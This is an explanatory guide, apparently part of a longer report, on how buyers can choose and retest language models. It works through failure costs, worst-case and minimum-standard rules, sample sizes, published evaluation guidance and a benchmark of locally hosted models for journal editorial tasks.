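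A results table should list each model's worst task score in its own row, because the average doesn't show it. But the lowest of several scores is partly bad luck. A model tested on 20 tasks will usually have a lower worst score than one tested on three, even if the two are equally consistent. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same tasks.

Publishing the full text of the prompts lets others find faulty ones. Thomas and Thomas checked 129 reworded problems in MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark, by looking for rewordings that most models failed after getting the original right. They flagged four as faulty. GPT-4o was the only one of the four models to give the expected answer to three of these. Removing the flagged problems moved GPT-4o from second place to last, because only three correct answers had separated first place from last.

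## How should a model be chosen when its ranking may not transfer?

A buyer should test models on the intended work and use public rankings only to decide which models to test. A ranking from a different kind of task is a weak guide to the order of closely matched models, but it can help rule out the least robust ones.

### Five steps, in order

1. List the tasks in the workload. For each one, note how often it comes up, what a failure costs and whether a person would catch it.
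2. Use public results to pick three or four models to test. Results on similar work count most. For example, an order-swap ranking helps in choosing a judge to compare pairs of answers but not one to score essays.
3. Test those models on real examples of each task. Run some examples several times and reword others as users would.
4. Set a minimum standard for each task where failure is expensive or dangerous, and drop any model that misses it. Set it before seeing the results, so that a favourite model can't influence it.
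5. Compare the remaining models on average performance and price.

Averages come last because good results on common tasks can hide a bad result on a rare one.

Guidance from 2026 supports much of this. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft from the US standards agency, proposes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation states its objectives before deciding what to measure. Under a technical specification described in iTeh Standards' *Overview of testing AI systems*, testers identify the risks and use them to decide which tests to run first.

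In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union published more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to survey public benchmarks first, check that the question format suits the intended use, and make the test as close to real use as practical. Evaluators should score every model the same way, but may vary the prompts between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A buyer who plans to tune the prompt after choosing a model should therefore tune it for each candidate before comparing them. The document does not cover agents, which need additional methods.

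### A choice between three models

Suppose a company receives 100,000 customer requests a month. Nine routine tasks, such as changing an address, account for 11,000 requests each, and the other 1,000 requests are to close an account. A routine failure costs $5 in staff time, and a failed closure costs $100 in compensation. The company is choosing among three equally priced models. Model A is the steadiest and fails least on all nine routine tasks, but it fails most on closures. Suppose for now that the company knows each model's failure rates exactly.

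| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on each routine task | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate on account closures | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Average failure rate over the ten tasks | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Monthly cost of routine failures | $4,950 | $9,900 | $19,800 |
| Monthly cost of failed closures | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Total monthly cost of failures | $12,950 | $14,900 | $22,800 |

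The best model depends on the rule the company uses:

- **Expected cost:** A is best, because its failures cost the least in total.
- **Minimum standard:** If the company accepts no more than 6% failed closures, A is out, and B is the cheaper of the other two.
- **Worst case:** C is best, because the failure rate on its worst task is 4%, compared with 5% for B and 8% for A.

If the cost estimates are right and complete, the company should choose A, but the choice depends on the cost of a failed closure. A is cheapest when that cost is below $165, B when it is between $165 and $495, and C when it is higher. A company that cannot tell whether a failed closure costs $100 or $300 has good reason to set a minimum standard instead of choosing by cost. So does a company whose failed closures would harm other people or break the law.

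The worst-case rule is hard to justify here because it ignores how often each task comes up and how much its failures cost. Following the rule would cost the company almost $10,000 a month more than choosing A. The rule makes more sense for a buyer who doesn't know the task frequencies or the failure costs.

Consistency matters even when two models fail equally often. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, developers can find and fix failures that always occur on the same tasks. If A's failed closures all involved joint accounts, the company could send joint accounts to its staff and use A for the rest. It could not do this if A failed on different accounts each time.

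### Using more than one model

The company could instead use A for routine requests and C for closures. Failures would then cost $7,950 a month, $5,000 less than with A alone, but running two models has costs of its own:

| | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Failures if every request reaches the right model | $7,950 |
| Extra failures if 5% of closures go to A by mistake | $250 |
| Extra failures if 1% of routine requests go to C by mistake | $150 |
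| Prompts, tests and monitoring for the second model | $2,000 |
| Total | $10,350 |

The combination is still $2,600 cheaper than A alone. It also meets the 6% standard, and its worst failure rate, about 3.3%, is lower than any single model's, so it is the best choice under all three rules.

That result depends on the number of requests. The combination stops saving money if the second model costs more than about $4,600 a month to maintain. A company with a tenth as many requests would save only about $460 a month before maintenance costs, so it would do better with A alone.

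Human review could be cheaper than a second model. Suppose a person checks each of A's closures for $3 and catches four out of five failures. The checks would cost $3,000 and the remaining failures would cost $1,600. A's total cost would then be $9,550, and its rate of failed closures would be 1.6%.

### How many test cases?

In practice, the company has to estimate the failure rates, and rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a model fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

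(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials, none of them failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that completes 30 runs without failing could therefore still have a failure rate of almost 10%. Model A, which fails on 8% of closures, would pass this test about one time in 12.

Forty-nine closures without a failure are enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 6%. But C, whose true rate is 3%, would manage this only 22% of the time, so the test would usually reject a good model. A larger test can allow some failures. With about 320 closures and no more than 12 failures allowed, C would pass about four times in five, and a model that fails exactly 6% of the time would pass only about one time in 20. B's 5% is so close to the limit that the company would need about 3,300 closures, more than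 three months' worth, to give B the same chance of passing as C.

These numbers assume independent trials, and several runs of one case are not independent. A model that fails one wording of a request is more likely to fail another, as the tests on reworded theorems showed. If each case has m runs, and r is the correlation between runs of the same case, then

effective number of trials = total runs / ( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

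Testing sixty closures in five wordings each takes 300 runs. If r is 0.5, these count as only 100 independent trials, so if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 1%. The company should therefore spend most of its testing budget on new cases, and reword enough of them to learn which wordings cause failures.

Testing many models also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten models that should fail each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. This is a reason to shortlist only a few models and to retest the winner on fresh cases. When a task comes up too rarely to provide enough cases for testing, the safest course is to have a person approve each case.

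### Published advice on choosing a model

In *CreditAudit*, Song and colleagues advise buyers to shortlist models with a low overall score spread, then choose the one with the highest average score. The advice is meant for agents and high-stakes work, where one deviation can derail a long series of steps. They say the rule is not universal, and that the average score can matter more when a model handles single requests under fixed instructions.

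Among the 13 models, the rule leads to Seed 1.6, which has the highest average score (81.9%) of the four models graded AAA. For work like TruthfulQA, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a better choice, because it scored 93.4% there against 88.3% for Seed 1.6 and the two were almost equally steady. The grades also depend on which models are in the study. Qwen3 32B barely earns its AAA, and adding one steadier model would lower its grade to AA even if its answers stayed the same.

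Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat very high accuracy on a task as a sign that a model is ready for it. They suggest that older tasks, which researchers stopped studying because models do so well on them, may already be suitable for sensitive uses. High accuracy is an easy way to screen models for routine work, where a few failures do little harm. Relying on it is riskier for tasks where a failure does serious harm, because even the models with near-perfect accuracy on film reviews changed some of their answers. Accuracy must also be measured on the task in question. Model A, for example, is 98.9% accurate over all of the company's requests but only 92% accurate on closures.

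Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent goes into production, with higher requirements for agents that act without human review. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable without that review. They keep safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare but serious violation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, makes a similar case and asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe failures are.

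Setting minimum levels is the best of the three approaches for high-stakes tasks, because a model has to meet them before its average counts. But Rabanser and colleagues don't say what the levels should be. The buyer also needs a limit on failures, since an agent can be consistently wrong.

### Twenty models for a journal's editorial work

Journals often cannot send unpublished manuscripts to outside AI services. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, therefore tested 20 models that a journal could run on its own desktop workstation. The eight tasks included checking a manuscript against the journal's rules and suggesting points that a reviewer might raise. No model led on every task, and Ozaki's choice of the best model for each of four roles came to four different models:

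| Role | Size of the chosen model | Its result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the journal's rules | 81 GB | 36 of 40 violations |
| Suggesting points for reviewers | 17 GB | 6 of 12 points |
| Checking figures | 17 GB | 5 of 5 defects |
| Looking up references | 9.6 GB | 4 of 4 journal abbreviations |

Qwen3.5 122B, an 81 GB model, ranked fifth of 17 on points for reviewers, but it got none of the four abbreviations right, even with access to the databases that contain them. Gemma 4, the smallest model to get all four right, ranked only tenth at checking the journal's rules.

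Running all four models at once would take 136 GiB of memory, and the workstation has 119 GiB. They fit if the journal loads them one at a time, so using several models requires either a bigger machine or some waiting.

The samples are too small to settle which model is best for each role. Two 17 GB models found all five figure defects, and one of them was also the best at suggesting points for reviewers, so three models could fill the four roles. The points for reviewers all came from reviews of a single preprint. By the formula for clean tests, a model that gets four out of four abbreviations right could still fail on about half of such references. Ozaki also ranked models by their best score over the prompts tried, which favours models that had more tries. These rankings measure accuracy, so they show that one model may not suit every task but don't show whether robustness transfers.

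The journal could also do much of the checking without a language model. In under a tenth of a second, Ozaki's 220-line program of fixed rules and arithmetic found 31 of the 40 violations, including four that the best model missed. Together, the program and that model found all 40. A buyer should therefore look for tasks that ordinary software can do before choosing models for the rest.

### Testing again after a change

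A test result applies only to the version and setup the buyer tested. In Ozaki's study, a newer Qwen model found eight more violations than a larger one from the previous generation. But when Ozaki ran the older model at higher numerical precision, which should, if anything, have helped, it found one fewer violation at the first step up and seven fewer at the second. Changing the prompt from an open request to a checklist raised one model's count from 23 to 30 and lowered the counts of two others. These results all come from one manuscript, but they show that an apparent improvement can make a model worse at a particular task.

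Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting a model at regular intervals even if it stays the same, because the databases, tools and documents around it change. There is little evidence on how often to do this. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

The most efficient way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and count only those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the update made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If the new version fails on eight cases that the old one got right and fixes one that it got wrong, the update has probably done harm, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. For a split of six to one, the figure is about 12%, so more testing would be needed.

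The new version also has to meet the minimum standard for each critical task. If C's failure rate on account closures rose from 3% to 7%, it would exceed the company's 6% limit, but the failure rate over all 100,000 requests would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.
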